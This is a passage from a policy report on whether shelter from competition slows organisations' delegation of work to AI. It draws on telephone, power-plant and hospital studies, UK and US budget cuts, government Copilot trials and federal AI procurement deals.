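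However, all three organisations were sheltered, so they could all have been slow for the same reason. The independent companies that competed with Bell, most of which entered the market after its patents expired in 1894, make a better comparison. A few of them bought Strowger's switches. The first exchange to use the switches opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892, 27 years before Bell's first dial telephones, and by 1904 AT&T was studying others in cities such as Dayton and Grand Rapids. Competition cannot be credited with the whole gap, because many early adopters ran small rural exchanges that struggled to provide a night service. Bell also competed with the independents for almost twenty years and still kept its operators.

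Once AT&T did mechanise a city, its monopoly did not protect the operators. Feigenbaum and Gross compared smaller cities before and after their first dial exchange with cities that had not yet switched, and found that the number of operators fell by nearly half. In a companion study, *Answering the Call of Automation*, they report that former operators were more likely to be in lower-paid work or out of work ten years later, although younger women found other jobs.

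The American tax authority had no competitors, but in the 1960s it began replacing the manual processing of tax returns with computers because the number of returns and the complexity of the tax code had outgrown manual methods. To make the change, it had to give taxpayers identification numbers, move work from local branches to central offices and review its whole organisation.

### Power plants that expected competition

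The American electricity industry offers a cleaner test, because some power plants came under competitive pressure while similar ones didn't. Until the mid-1990s, most power companies had local monopolies, and state regulators set prices to cover their approved costs, so the companies had little reason to cut costs. By 2000, almost half the states had passed laws opening the industry to competition. Plants owned by cities and cooperatives remained largely outside these reforms.

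Fabrizio, Rose and Wolfram (2007), in *Do Markets Reduce Costs?*, followed large fossil-fuel plants from 1981 to 1999. They estimated how the inputs each plant used for a given amount of electricity changed once its state opened formal hearings on reform. Investor-owned plants in reforming states cut their inputs compared with both of the other groups:

| Compared with | Number of staff | Costs other than fuel |
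|---|---|---|
| Investor-owned plants in other states | 3% lower | 5% lower |
| Publicly and cooperatively owned plants | 6% lower | 12% lower |

The second row is less reliable. Public plants were smaller and newer on average, and Fabrizio and colleagues found no clear difference between public and private plants among the older ones. But public plants had already started to fall behind in the late 1980s, when regulators began experimenting with financial incentives for private companies. The estimates add up to a staff cut of about 12% at private plants in reforming states, relative to public ones, between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s.

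The savings began before customers could choose a supplier. On average, hearings opened 2.6 years before a state passed its law, and customer choice came later still, if at all. Managers apparently cut costs because they expected competition. They may also have done so because many states had frozen prices, which let a company keep whatever it saved. The study can't separate the fear of closure from the prospect of gain.

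Almost all the savings came from plants that had been expensive to run, which cut their inputs by 10 to 12%. Plants that were already efficient hardly changed. So the old monopoly had allowed managers to be wasteful, but many ran their plants efficiently anyway.

Fabrizio and colleagues found no measurable fuel savings, though their annual data could easily miss an improvement of half a per cent. They also lost track of plants that utilities sold to other companies, because the new owners no longer had to report the same figures. In *Imperfect Markets versus Imperfect Regulation in U.S. Electricity Generation*, Cicala studied another source of savings, choosing which plants to run each hour. Using data from 1999 to 2012, he estimates that markets cut production costs by about $3 billion a year.

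These studies found only small amounts of slack. A monopoly that overspends by 5% is forgoing a much smaller saving than an agency that turns down an AI caseworker at a tenth of the cost of a human one, so the power plant studies don't show how large a saving a manager sheltered from competition would ignore.

### English hospitals and marginal seats

English public hospitals are closer to the organisations in the disempowerment argument. Patients don't pay, no shareholders collect the savings, and the government decides which hospitals to close. But a hospital can still lose patients to its neighbours, and it loses revenue when it does, because public purchasers pay a fixed national price for each treatment.

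It is hard to tell whether nearby rivals make a hospital better run, because the government may find it easier to close a hospital when there is a good one nearby, which would leave well-managed hospitals with fewer rivals. *The impact of competition on management quality* (Bloom, Propper and colleagues, 2015) uses political pressure against closures to address this problem. Closing a hospital loses votes, so governments avoid doing it where an election is close. Between 1997 and 2005, England closed or merged many hospitals, but fewer in areas with many marginal seats, which the governing Labour party had narrowly won or lost. Some hospitals therefore kept a rival for reasons that had little to do with the quality of their management.

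Researchers interviewed managers and doctors at 100 hospital trusts in 2006 and scored how well each trust monitored its work, set targets and managed staff. One more rival within 30 kilometres raised the score by 0.4 standard deviations. The paper also reports a 9.7% improvement in survival after emergency heart attacks. About 17% of these patients died, so this presumably means a 9.7% fall in deaths, or between one and two fewer deaths per hundred patients.

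Marginal seats might improve hospitals in other ways, for instance if ministers sent them extra money. Bloom and colleagues therefore also controlled for close elections around the hospital itself, so that the estimate relied only on those around its rivals, and the result barely changed. They also found no link between marginal seats and spending per patient. Nor did marginal seats improve exam results at secondary schools, where local authorities decide on closures. The design is careful, but the estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is about 0.17, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.7.

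The managers had little reason to fear that their hospital would go bankrupt, because closures were rare, but hospital chief executives didn't stay in their jobs long. A director whose organisation can't fail may still lose her job if it compares badly with its neighbours, and this seems to be enough to change how she runs it. Judging whether an organisation is sheltered from competition by its risk of closure therefore misses a threat that matters a great deal to the person making the decision.

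Still, a management score doesn't measure how much a hospital delegates to machines. Hospitals that track their results and set targets probably notice sooner when a machine could do a task better, but they may also notice sooner when a machine makes mistakes.

### Management scores by ownership

Larger surveys compare public and private hospitals directly but provide much weaker evidence about causes. The World Management Survey used interviews to score management practices at about 2,000 hospitals in nine countries. Scores were higher at hospitals that the government didn't own and at those in more competitive markets. Larger hospitals and those with more clinically trained managers also scored higher.

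*Management practices in hospitals* (Lucifora, 2023) used interviews from 2010 to compare 1,183 hospitals in seven countries. Public hospitals scored lower than private ones on management practices in every country, which makes it less likely that one country's rules explain the gap. But public hospitals often take patients whom private ones avoid, and their managers may not be allowed to set pay or dismiss staff, so the two groups differ in much more than their protection from competition.

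Ownership also doesn't explain most of the differences in how well hospitals are run. According to VoxEU, where economists summarise their research, over 80% of the variation in hospital management scores is between hospitals in the same country. Knowing only that a hospital is public is a poor guide to how well it is run, and probably to when it will adopt AI.

The category "not government-owned" also puts charities together with commercial hospitals. Whether they belong together depends largely on where a charity gets its money.

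### Nonprofits that live on fees and nonprofits that live on gifts

Most of the money that American charities receive is payment for services. The Urban Institute, a research organisation, estimated that fees provided nearly three-quarters of charities' income in 2013. About a third of those fees came from government, including public health insurance. Private gifts provided about 13% and government grants about 8%. Hospitals and universities dominate these totals, so the average small charity gets a much larger share of its income from gifts.

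A charity hospital that depends on fees faces competitive pressure in nearly the same way as a commercial one. An insurer can send patients elsewhere or pay less for each treatment, and if the hospital runs out of money it closes. The ban on distributing profits, which Hansmann thought would attract customers who can't judge quality, doesn't bring in any money by itself.

A charity that runs a telephone line for lonely pensioners and lives on bequests could face a rival whose AI system answers ten times as many calls for the same money. The callers pay neither of them, so the rival can't take away the charity's income by being cheaper. It has to persuade the donors, many of whom may give precisely because they want a person to answer the telephone. The charity could keep people answering the calls for as long as its donors feel that way.

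Many donors compare charities by how little they spend on administration. *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle* (Gregory and Howard, 2009) describes how this leads charities to spend too little on computers, training and office staff. Donors' unwillingness to pay for expensive AI systems slows adoption by organisations, but it also makes free chatbots very attractive to employees with several grant reports due in the same week.

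Government grants fall somewhere in between. They shelter a charity from its customers, but the ministry can ask for more cases per pound when the grant is up for renewal. The charity is then much like the benefits office with a fixed budget, except that the ministry can also give the work to someone else.

The best evidence on how much nonprofit status changes behaviour comes from California, which around 1990 started paying much more to hospitals that treated many poor patients. Duggan (2000), in *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, compared how hospitals responded. Nonprofit and commercial hospitals sought the newly profitable poor patients to a similar degree. Public hospitals didn't, because local governments reduced their subsidies as the new money came in. Duggan concluded that the important difference between the owners was the soft budget constraint of government hospitals.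 The California case suggests that limits on profit won't do much to keep a fee-funded charity from delegating to AI.

*Making Profits and Providing Care* (Horwitz, 2005) found somewhat larger differences by ownership in the services that American hospitals offer. Commercial hospitals were the most likely to offer profitable services, government hospitals were the most likely to offer unprofitable ones, and nonprofits came in between. When Medicare made home health care profitable, commercial hospitals moved into it much faster than the others, and they left faster when payments fell. Nonprofit status may therefore somewhat delay a hospital's response to financial incentives, though Horwitz's comparison lacks the clear before-and-after change in incentives that Duggan's has.

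### AI in American hospitals

Hospitals also provide the best evidence of how AI spreads under different owners. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), from the US health department's technology office, reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. These systems estimate, for example, which patients are likely to deteriorate or miss an appointment.

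Government-owned hospitals were less likely to use predictive AI, but so were small, rural and independent ones, and many hospitals are all of these at once. About 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used it, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. This gap suggests that money and technical staff matter at least as much as the owner's legal form. An independent charity hospital may well adopt AI more slowly than a commercial chain without being any better protected from competitive pressure.

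AI use grew fastest in office work. The share of AI-using hospitals that used it for billing rose from 36% to 61% in one year. We would expect this from organisations that depend on fees, whatever their tax status, because insurers that use software to reject claims give hospitals a strong reason to use software to write them.

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) found that, of the hospitals that used predictive models in 2023, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with higher profit margins and those in larger systems were more likely to run these tests. So a poor independent hospital may adopt AI late and then supervise it badly. It could then delegate more, in the sense used in this report, than a rich hospital that bought the same model years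 earlier.

### How much time shelter bought

One cause of Bell's delay, having to reorganise everything around a new machine, should also slow down any office that wants to replace its caseworkers with AI. The other cause should matter less. Small towns waited sixty years for a switch because AT&T had to install equipment in each exchange, but software costs much less to copy. Among hospitals with predictive models, 79% got them from the company that already supplied their electronic records, so for many of them AI came with a system they had already bought.

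AT&T's operators could not have installed an automatic exchange by themselves, whereas a caseworker can start using a chatbot before her director has heard of it. We can therefore learn almost nothing about individual use of AI from the history of telephones. The switch to dialling is also easier to date than the switch to AI, because newspapers announced the night each town would change over, and nobody will announce when a caseworker stops reading the files.

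The studies suggest that shelter from competition delayed organisational adoption by years, but by no more than 27. Bell started automating 27 years after the first of its competitors did, but its early trials showed no real savings, so shelter can explain only part of that gap. The British state service finished automating two years before AT&T, and the Australian one finished thirteen years after AT&T. Operators eventually lost the work in every telephone system. The hospital studies don't show how long shelter delayed adoption, because they record management at a single date.

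Shelter from competition may also have left a small, permanent surplus of staff. Private power plants that expected competition ended up with 6 to 12% fewer workers relative to public ones, and the gap was still growing when the data ended in 1999. In a benefits office with two hundred caseworkers, a 12% surplus would be about 24 jobs. If AI reduced the number of caseworkers the office needs to ten, the same percentage would be about one job.

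## Budget documents and office trials in government

A government office can keep more caseworkers than it needs until the finance ministry cuts its funding. Finance ministries put their plans in writing, so budget documents should show whether pressure to delegate to AI reaches tax-funded offices. But a government can cut a budget for reasons unrelated to AI, or promise that AI will make up for a cut and then leave every decision with the same officials.

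Since 2025, Britain has cut its central administration budgets, the United States has cut its federal workforce, and officials in both countries have said that technology, including AI, would help. There is much less evidence that either government has handed decisions to AI as a result.

### What Britain cut

HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* set departments' day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29. Departments also agreed to cut their administration budgets by at least 16% in real terms by 2029–30, according to Global Government Forum's *UK Spending Review sets out how government will make reform*. Civil Service World puts the saving at £2.2 billion.

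Most departments agreed to the same cut, 10% by 2028–29 and another 5% a year later. City AM's *Spending Review* reported that Paul Johnson, then director of the Institute for Fiscal Studies, said this was "not the result of a serious department by department analysis". The Treasury is very unlikely to have arrived at 15% for both the defence ministry and the culture department by working out which tasks AI could do. The Institute for Government, a think tank, was disappointed that ministers didn't publish their plan for the civil service alongside the cuts.

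The administration budget was cut, but the size of the cut is almost no evidence of what AI can do. The cut still puts pressure on managers, who have to find the savings somewhere.

A less noticed commitment may matter more in the long run. In the Office for Value for Money's *Departmental Efficiency Plans* (2025), the government commits to expecting efficiencies of at least 1% from every department in every future year. The Office, a temporary unit set up to look for savings, counts only technical efficiencies, meaning more output for the same money or the same output for less. If a department's workload stays the same and it takes the whole gain as savings, after ten years it will need

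0.99^10 = 90%

of its original budget, and after twenty years 82%. Nobody has to mention AI for this to favour delegation. Managers will use up the easy savings first, such as empty offices and duplicate software, and AI will probably be getting cheaper in the meantime.

### How much of the saving depends on AI

Departments plan to save £13.8 billion a year by 2028–29, about 4% of their day-to-day budgets. City AM reported that AI would play a big role in this, but few of the savings have a separate figure for AI:

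| Department | Yearly saving by 2028–29 | Where it should come from |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | £19m | AI for everyday office tasks |
| Science and technology | £7m | AI for summaries, drafting and repetitive work |
| Environment | £7m | AI and automation in registration, licensing and approvals |
| Treasury | £6m | AI for correspondence, sanctions casework and policy work |

These come to £39 million, or 0.3% of the total. The true share must be higher, because other departments combine AI with other reforms in their figures. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits, expects £177 million from digital improvements that include AI, and the justice ministry expects £121 million from a similar mixture. Nearly two-thirds of the £13.8 billion comes from higher productivity in the National Health Service (NHS), where the Office doesn't separate new technology from better use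 of operating theatres or lower spending on temporary staff.

Even the science department, which is responsible for AI policy, expects to save £13 million by replacing contractors with civil servants, almost twice what it expects to save by using AI.

The energy department's £19 million is also "non cash-releasing", meaning staff gain time but the department doesn't give up any money. The housing department expects AI to save 500,000 hours a year. If a full-time post is 225 days of 7.4 hours, that is the work of 300 people, but the department could use the hours to answer letters sooner instead of cutting posts.

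The Treasury comes closest to presenting AI as a way to absorb a budget cut. Its administration budget will fall by 10% in real terms by 2028–29, so it "will need to get smaller". It plans to have AI allocate incoming letters and draft replies from standard lines, which would let it shrink the central team that handles them. AI would then replace staff, though drafting from standard lines takes very little judgement.

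### The Prime Minister's rule

In March 2025 the British government announced a "mantra" for the civil service: nobody should spend substantive time on a task that digital tools or AI can do better, faster and to the same standard. The mantra appeared in *Prime Minister* (2025), a press release previewing a speech by Keir Starmer.

This slogan is roughly the opposite of a floor, because it takes tasks away from people as soon as AI is good enough, with no exception for decisions about someone's income or liberty. If officials applied it literally, a benefits office would have to stop using caseworkers once an AI matched their standard and worked faster, even if the switch saved no money. But it comes from a press release and has no legal force or budget. Somebody also still has to judge whether the AI meets the standard, and the director of the benefits office can always say that it doesn't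 yet.

The same press release promised up to £45 billion in savings and productivity benefits from digitising public services. Starmer's text describes this as the gain before AI is considered.

Later that month the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending, gave reasons for caution in *Use of AI in Government*. It reported that an estimated 28% of central government's computer systems were out of date in 2024, and that 21 of the 72 riskiest had no funding for repairs. AT&T had a similar problem when it tried to automate its switchboards.

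### Comparison with private firms

The American government offered federal employees pay until September 2025 if they resigned. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, explained the offer partly by arguing that prosperity would grow if people moved from less productive public jobs to more productive private ones.

This argument can justify a cut even if no rival takes any work from the government. It is also hard to test because a tax inspector, unlike a salesman, has no sales figures.

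In the British efficiency plans, cost comparisons with private firms often favour the public sector. The energy department estimates that its own experts are in some cases 40 to 60% cheaper than contractors and consultants, and several other departments plan to bring digital work in-house. But HMRC intends to replace its ageing systems with commercial software, partly because it is cheaper to run. Such comparisons can therefore protect civil servants' jobs as well as threaten them. They are unlikely to protect caseworkers if a department compares them with an AI system that costs a tenth as much.

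### Minutes saved in the office trials

In the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), twelve public bodies gave 20,000 employees an AI assistant for the last three months of 2024. Copilot drafts documents, summarises meetings and searches files inside Microsoft's office programs. Towards the end, 7,115 users filled in a survey that asked them to choose a range for the time they saved each day, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The Government Digital Service took the midpoint of each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and calculated an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year.

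In the survey, 82% of respondents didn't want to go back to working without Copilot, but only about 36% of licence holders answered. If the others saved no time, the average saving falls to nine minutes. That estimate is too low, since around 80% of licence holders were using Copilot, though this counts anyone who had used it at least once in the past 30 days.

The Department for Business and Trade took part with 1,000 Copilot licences and ran its own study. It gave about 70% of the licences to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. For that study, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), 300 people kept a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it.

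The department then made two sensible corrections. If someone threw away what Copilot produced, or did a task only because Copilot made it possible, the time spent counted as a loss. Average hours saved per task changed considerably:

| Task | Before corrections | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
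| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

Multiplying the average time saved on each type of task by how often people recorded it gives nearly an hour per person per day before the corrections and about 24 minutes after them. The corrected figure is very close to the cross-government one, but both rely on users guessing how long they would have taken without Copilot, so they could easily share the same error. The results also differ for particular tasks. Users in the larger trial thought Copilot saved them nine minutes on jobs like scheduling meetings, whereas the diaries, with only 14 cases, show it adding more than half an hour.

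Australia tested the same product in 2024. More than 2,000 participants from over 50 agencies contributed to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Copilot for Microsoft 365* (2024). The evaluation drew on surveys, interviews, focus groups and six evaluations by individual agencies, so it too relied heavily on what participants said. In the agency's *Evaluation findings*, one participant worried about losing deep knowledge of topics, and another worried that the public service would become dependent on a single vendor. The loss of knowledge matters more for delegation, because officials who no longer know a subject can't check what the AI writes about it.

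A later British study used a better comparison. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared 1,716 Copilot users with 2,535 colleagues who had no licence, adjusting for job, grade and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. However, managers and colleagues had often chosen who got a licence, nobody had measured the staff's work before the trial, and every outcome was self-reported. The trial also left out frontline staff in job centres, so it provides very little evidence about staff who deal with claimants.

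### Output

The Department for Business and Trade also watched a few people work. Six Copilot users and five colleagues without it did the same short exercises, and an analyst scored the results from 1 to 5 without knowing who had produced them:

| Exercise | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
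| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

With eleven participants, one skilled or careless person could change any of these results. Still, they show that a survey of time saved can miss errors and even slower work. People using Copilot finished their slides almost eight minutes sooner but got far more of them wrong. They were slower and less accurate at data analysis, although diary-keepers believed Copilot saved them time on it.

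The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, and colleagues without licences hadn't noticed any improvement. But it said productivity wasn't a key aim of the study, so these findings are weak evidence that there was no gain.

The 26 minutes a day that Copilot users reported saving is about 6% of a 7.4-hour working day. British public service productivity grew by 0.2% a year between 1997 and 2019, despite two decades of digital programmes, according to Esnaashari and colleagues. At that rate, a 6% gain would take about thirty years. Copilot may be that much better than everything before it, but a finance minister would be unwise to assume so from a survey.

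### Turning minutes into posts

Suppose that a finance ministry takes the 26 minutes at face value. Across all 20,000 licence holders, the time saved is worth

20,000 × 26 / 444 = 1,171

full-time posts, where 444 is the number of minutes in the working day. That is one post for every 17 licences. If a post costs £50,000 a year, a licence pays for itself at anything below about £2,900. Microsoft's list price was $30 a month, so the cost of the software is not what makes the saving doubtful. The ministry has to assume several other things before it can bank the money:

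| Assumption | If it is wrong |
|---|---|
| People who skipped the survey save as much as those who answered | The saving falls to about 420 posts if they save nothing |
| Users know how long they would have taken without Copilot | The saving could be much smaller, or larger |
| Nobody has to correct the results later | Some of the time saved reappears as work for a colleague |
| Managers can combine the spare minutes | Seventeen people finish a little earlier, but nobody's job is free |
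| Managers then remove posts | Staff do more or better work and the budget stays the same |

The last assumption mostly did not hold in the trials. Staff at the Department for Work and Pensions reported spending the time they saved on project delivery, planning or support for senior leaders. Some staff at the Department for Business and Trade used it for training or a lunchtime walk.

A finance ministry can avoid the whole problem by cutting the budget first. Consider a head office with 200 staff that faces a 15% cut and spends nearly all its money on pay. It has to lose 30 posts. If every assumption in the table holds, Copilot makes up for

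200 × 26 / 444 = 12

of them. For the other 18, the director has to drop some work, let the queue grow, or find an AI system that does whole tasks without a person. A cut that an office assistant can't cover may therefore push the office from using AI to delegating to it, even if the ministry never asked for that.

### The United States cut staff first

The American federal government reduced its staff much faster. In February 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to hire no more than one person for every four who left, and to prepare for large-scale redundancies. By November, according to the director of the Office of Personnel Management, about 317,000 people had left that year and 68,000 had joined. The net loss was roughly a tenth of the civilian workforce.

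Later in February, the White House budget office and the Office of Personnel Management told agencies how to plan their reductions. They suggested automating routine tasks, closing field offices, removing layers of management and using fewer contractors. The clearest claim about AI came in May, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, asked about cuts at the tax authority, told members of Congress that better IT and the AI boom could improve tax collection. The tax authority had lost about a quarter of its staff by the middle of the year.

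But most of those who left did so voluntarily, many by accepting the resignation offer. An agency that wanted AI to take over particular work would have chosen that work first and then cut the jobs of the people who did it. Here the employees decided who left, and their managers had to work out afterwards who or what could replace them. AI looks more like something agencies hoped would make up for the cuts than the reason for them.

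Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, covers how agencies may use AI. It tells them to remove obstacles to adoption, appoint chief AI officers and publish AI strategies. It sets no target for reducing staff. It calls AI "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, such as whether someone gets a benefit. Agencies must test such a system before using it, monitor it, provide suitable human oversight and give people a way to appeal. An agency may therefore base an important decision mainly on AI if it takes these precautions. An agency that has just lost a quarter of its staff may struggle most with providing the oversight.

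### Whether decisions changed hands

The official examples in Britain mostly involve paperwork. In a speech published by the UK government, the deputy prime minister described a tool that records and transcribes probation officers' conversations with offenders. Officers save hours of typing and still decide what to do about the offender. Staff in the trials used Copilot in similar ways, but legal and policy staff found it less suitable because they needed every word to be right.

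The diaries do contain a sign of small-scale delegation. For about half of the emails and meeting summaries, users at Business and Trade spent less time checking than they would have without Copilot. Copilot may have made fewer mistakes than they did, but 22% of diary-keepers had seen it present false or misleading information as fact, and another 11% weren't sure whether they had. A summary that nobody checks properly can influence a decision even when an official signs the decision.

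Some of the efficiency plans go beyond paperwork. The environment department wants to use AI and automation in licensing and approvals, and the Treasury wants to use AI to speed up its sanctions casework. In either case, the software might decide cases or sort them for an official to decide. The plans date from 2025 and don't show whether departments have carried them out.

### Budgets that grew

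Government Transformation's *Spending Review 2025* lists the NHS, defence, energy and digital reform among the many parts of the British state that got more money. The core schools budget will rise to £69.5 billion by 2028–29, and probation will get up to £700 million more. By comparison, the remote check-ins that the justice ministry is considering for offenders would save about 27,000 hours of probation staff time a year, equivalent to 16 posts. In the United States, the hiring limit exempted public safety, immigration enforcement and law enforcement.

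Departments that received more money still have to find savings. The energy department, for example, has to find efficiencies of 8.7%. Teachers got a 4% pay rise, as cost disease would predict, but schools have to fund the first percentage point through higher productivity and smarter spending. A later Budget required further efficiencies from every department but allowed the NHS and the defence ministry to keep and reinvest theirs, Civil Service World reported.

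The NHS is the most important case because it accounts for well over half of the day-to-day budgets in the efficiency plans. It may keep all of the £8.95 billion that it hopes to save each year, so it doesn't need to dismiss staff to balance its budget. But the government is also raising NHS spending on technology and transformation by nearly 50%. Kornai's hospitals similarly bought the latest equipment because someone else would pay for it. The NHS plans to expand digital triage in its app, which helps determine what kind of care a patient gets. The Office for Value for Money doesn't specify how much of this AI would do or whether a nurse would check the result. If no nurse does, software will be making one of the more consequential decisions in the efficiency plans, even though the NHS's budget is growing.

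## Procurement records: how governments buy AI

Most of the AI that governments use comes from competing companies, so purchasing can bring competitive pressure into an agency that has no rivals. Suppliers cut prices to win a large customer, software companies add AI to products that agencies already rent, and contractors use AI to underbid each other for public work. American records from 2025 and 2026 show that federal agencies could get leading AI systems for almost nothing. After a dispute with one supplier over limits on the use of its AI, the Pentagon turned to other suppliers.

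### A dollar per agency

In April 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA) launched OneGov, a programme that negotiates technology prices for the whole federal government. That August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each agreed to supply their AI systems for a dollar or less:

| | Price agreed in August 2025 | Price in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 50% off, charged by use, until December 2028 |
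| Claude | $1 | 40% off, charged by use, until January 2029 |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |

The later prices come from GSA's *Buy SI*, where SI stands for "super intelligence". Google has extended its offer twice, according to FedScoop's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*.

A dollar can't cover the computing for an agency with thousands of users. MeriTalk's *GSA Expands OneGov Offerings With OpenAI’s ChatGPT* puts OpenAI's standard licence fee, which the new agreement waives, at $15 per user per month. For an agency with 10,000 users, that would be

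10,000 × 15 × 12 = $1.8 million

a year. A director who needs $1.8 million has to explain what the agency will get for it, but nobody has to justify spending a dollar. OneGov also spares her much of the negotiating.

Access to AI spread without many people having to make a decision. In FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*, Birgit Smeltzer of GSA says that more than 120 orders had made AI available to about 3.4 million people by May 2026, or roughly 28,000 people per order. She also says that prices will "eventually increase". At the same event, an adviser at the Transportation Department told career officials that "the worst thing you can do is not be innovative". Hearing that from a senior colleague gives an official a reason to place an order even if no other agency can take over her work.

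GSA says the prices are low because agencies wanted to try AI before committing to a long purchase. That is sensible, since the new agreement has no minimum spend and an agency that finds ChatGPT useless can stop using it. But an office that has reorganised its work around a product will find it harder to stop. Suppose the benefits office spends $400,000 a year at half price. When the discount ends, the same use will cost $800,000, unless OpenAI has cut its list prices by then. GSA warns that usage costs can grow quickly and advises agencies to set limits. A director could also cover the bill by leaving posts empty, in which case the cheap trial would have given the office a reason to delegate. The new ChatGPT price took effect only in October 2026, so it is too early to know how directors will respond.

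The White House budget office had already issued rules against supplier lock-in in memorandum M-25-22, Vought's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). AI contracts must include protections such as the right to move data and models to another supplier, and agencies should decide in advance what would make them stop using a system. The memo also encourages agencies to favour suppliers that don't use exclusive discounts or similar incentives to concentrate spending. GSA's temporary one-dollar deals fit poorly with that advice, although it made similar deals with several rivals at once. The rules apply to solicitations issued from 30 September 2025, a few weeks after the first of those deals.

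### What an order shows

GSA credits its AI agreements with saving about $1.4 billion across 3.5 million employees, or $400 each. Presumably it compares the discounted prices with what agencies would otherwise have paid. If so, the reported saving grows whenever an agency accepts a cheap licence, even one it would never have bought at full price, and doesn't depend on how much work the AI does.

A purchase order is good evidence of access and price, but it provides almost no evidence of delegation. Most of GSA's own staff, for example, never used the chatbot the agency gave them. Charging by use will make the records slightly more informative, because a very small bill would rule out heavy use of that product. But an invoice wouldn't show whether a large bill came from caseworkers editing their letters or from a system that decides claims.

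Agencies also have to publish yearly lists of their AI uses. In early 2026, FedScoop reviewed these lists for mentions of Claude and found agencies using it for chatbots and workflow automation. FedScoop's *Anthropic says Trump ban puts federal contractor partnerships ‘in jeopardy’* describes the lists as imperfect and likely to miss some uses.

### AI that arrives in an update

An agency can also acquire AI without ordering it. Companies that make word processors and email programs compete mainly for business customers, so they add the AI features that businesses want. Agencies that subscribe to the same programs get those features too. GSA reminds buyers that their existing tools may include AI, and many hospitals got their predictive AI this way.

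M-25-22 exempts a product if the public can widely buy it and it has substantial uses besides AI. An ordinary word processor that suggests text would probably be exempt, but one that people use mainly for its AI would not. For covered products, agencies should consider making suppliers notify them before adding new AI features, but they don't have to require this.

If an update to the benefits office's specialised case-management system adds a button that recommends a decision, the memo applies because the public can't buy that system. The memo probably doesn't apply if an update to the office's ordinary word processor lets caseworkers summarise medical reports. Yet a caseworker who reads only the summary has delegated part of the decision, even though nobody at the office chose to introduce the feature.

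MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* gives a private-sector example of how easily staff can miss it when an update adds AI to software they already use. Human resources employees at a hospitality company uploaded sensitive records through WhatsApp after the app had added an AI assistant. The story comes from someone who sells security software, and it is about privacy rather than delegating decisions to AI. Purchasing records can't show how common such cases are in government, because the software contract may look the same before and after the update.

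### Contractors who delegate for the agency

Contractors provide a large share of public services, and they face competition that their government customers don't. For example, a ministry might pay a company to assess disability claims. The company employs 100 assessors at $60,000 each, or $6 million a year. A rival has AI read the files and keeps only 30 assessors, which costs $1.8 million in pay and, say, $500,000 for the AI. If the rival bids $4 million, it still makes $1.7 million, while the first company would lose $2 million at that price. The first company has to copy its rival or lose the contract, and either way the ministry has delegated most of the reading to AI without buying any itself.

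M-25-22 only lightly covers contractors' own use of AI. It excludes AI that a contractor chooses to use but the contract doesn't require. The memo predicts that suppliers will increasingly use AI where the government may not expect it, and agencies must decide whether a particular contract should require disclosure. Agencies also need privacy terms if the contractor's AI will handle personal information. But a company that met those terms could let AI do most of an assessor's work.

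Contractors' use of AI became more visible in February 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude and contractors had to find out where they used it. *U.S. Government Bans Use Of Anthropic Products*, a guide to the ban by the law firm Taft, mentions its use for proposals, code, document review and data analysis. Most of these uses support other work, and the guide doesn't describe contractors letting AI decide what happens to members of the public. There is therefore very little direct evidence for the contractor route, though the theory behind it is strong.

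### The Pentagon, which does have rivals

The armed forces can lose a war to a rival, so they should face stronger competitive pressure than any other part of government. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform for commercial AI, to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The platform started with Gemini and added military versions of ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026.

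Use grew quickly, though officials count it in different ways. The Pentagon's technology chief said in June that 1.5 million people used AI every day, up from 80,000 users in December (DefenseScoop, 2026). Daily use by that many people seems unlikely, since the Pentagon counted about 1.6 million people who had used GenAI.mil at all in its first six months. By September, the platform had drawn more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

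Much of the known use is office work. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* lists memos, slides and paperwork for awards, and some service members doubted that the platform could do much more. The Army has since built a chatbot that tells recruiters which waiver an applicant needs. Another team's leader says its AI agent cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Officials have also talked of using GenAI.mil to generate reports to Congress (Hale 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). Elected politicians supervise the military partly through those reports, so it matters whether anyone at the Pentagon checks them closely.

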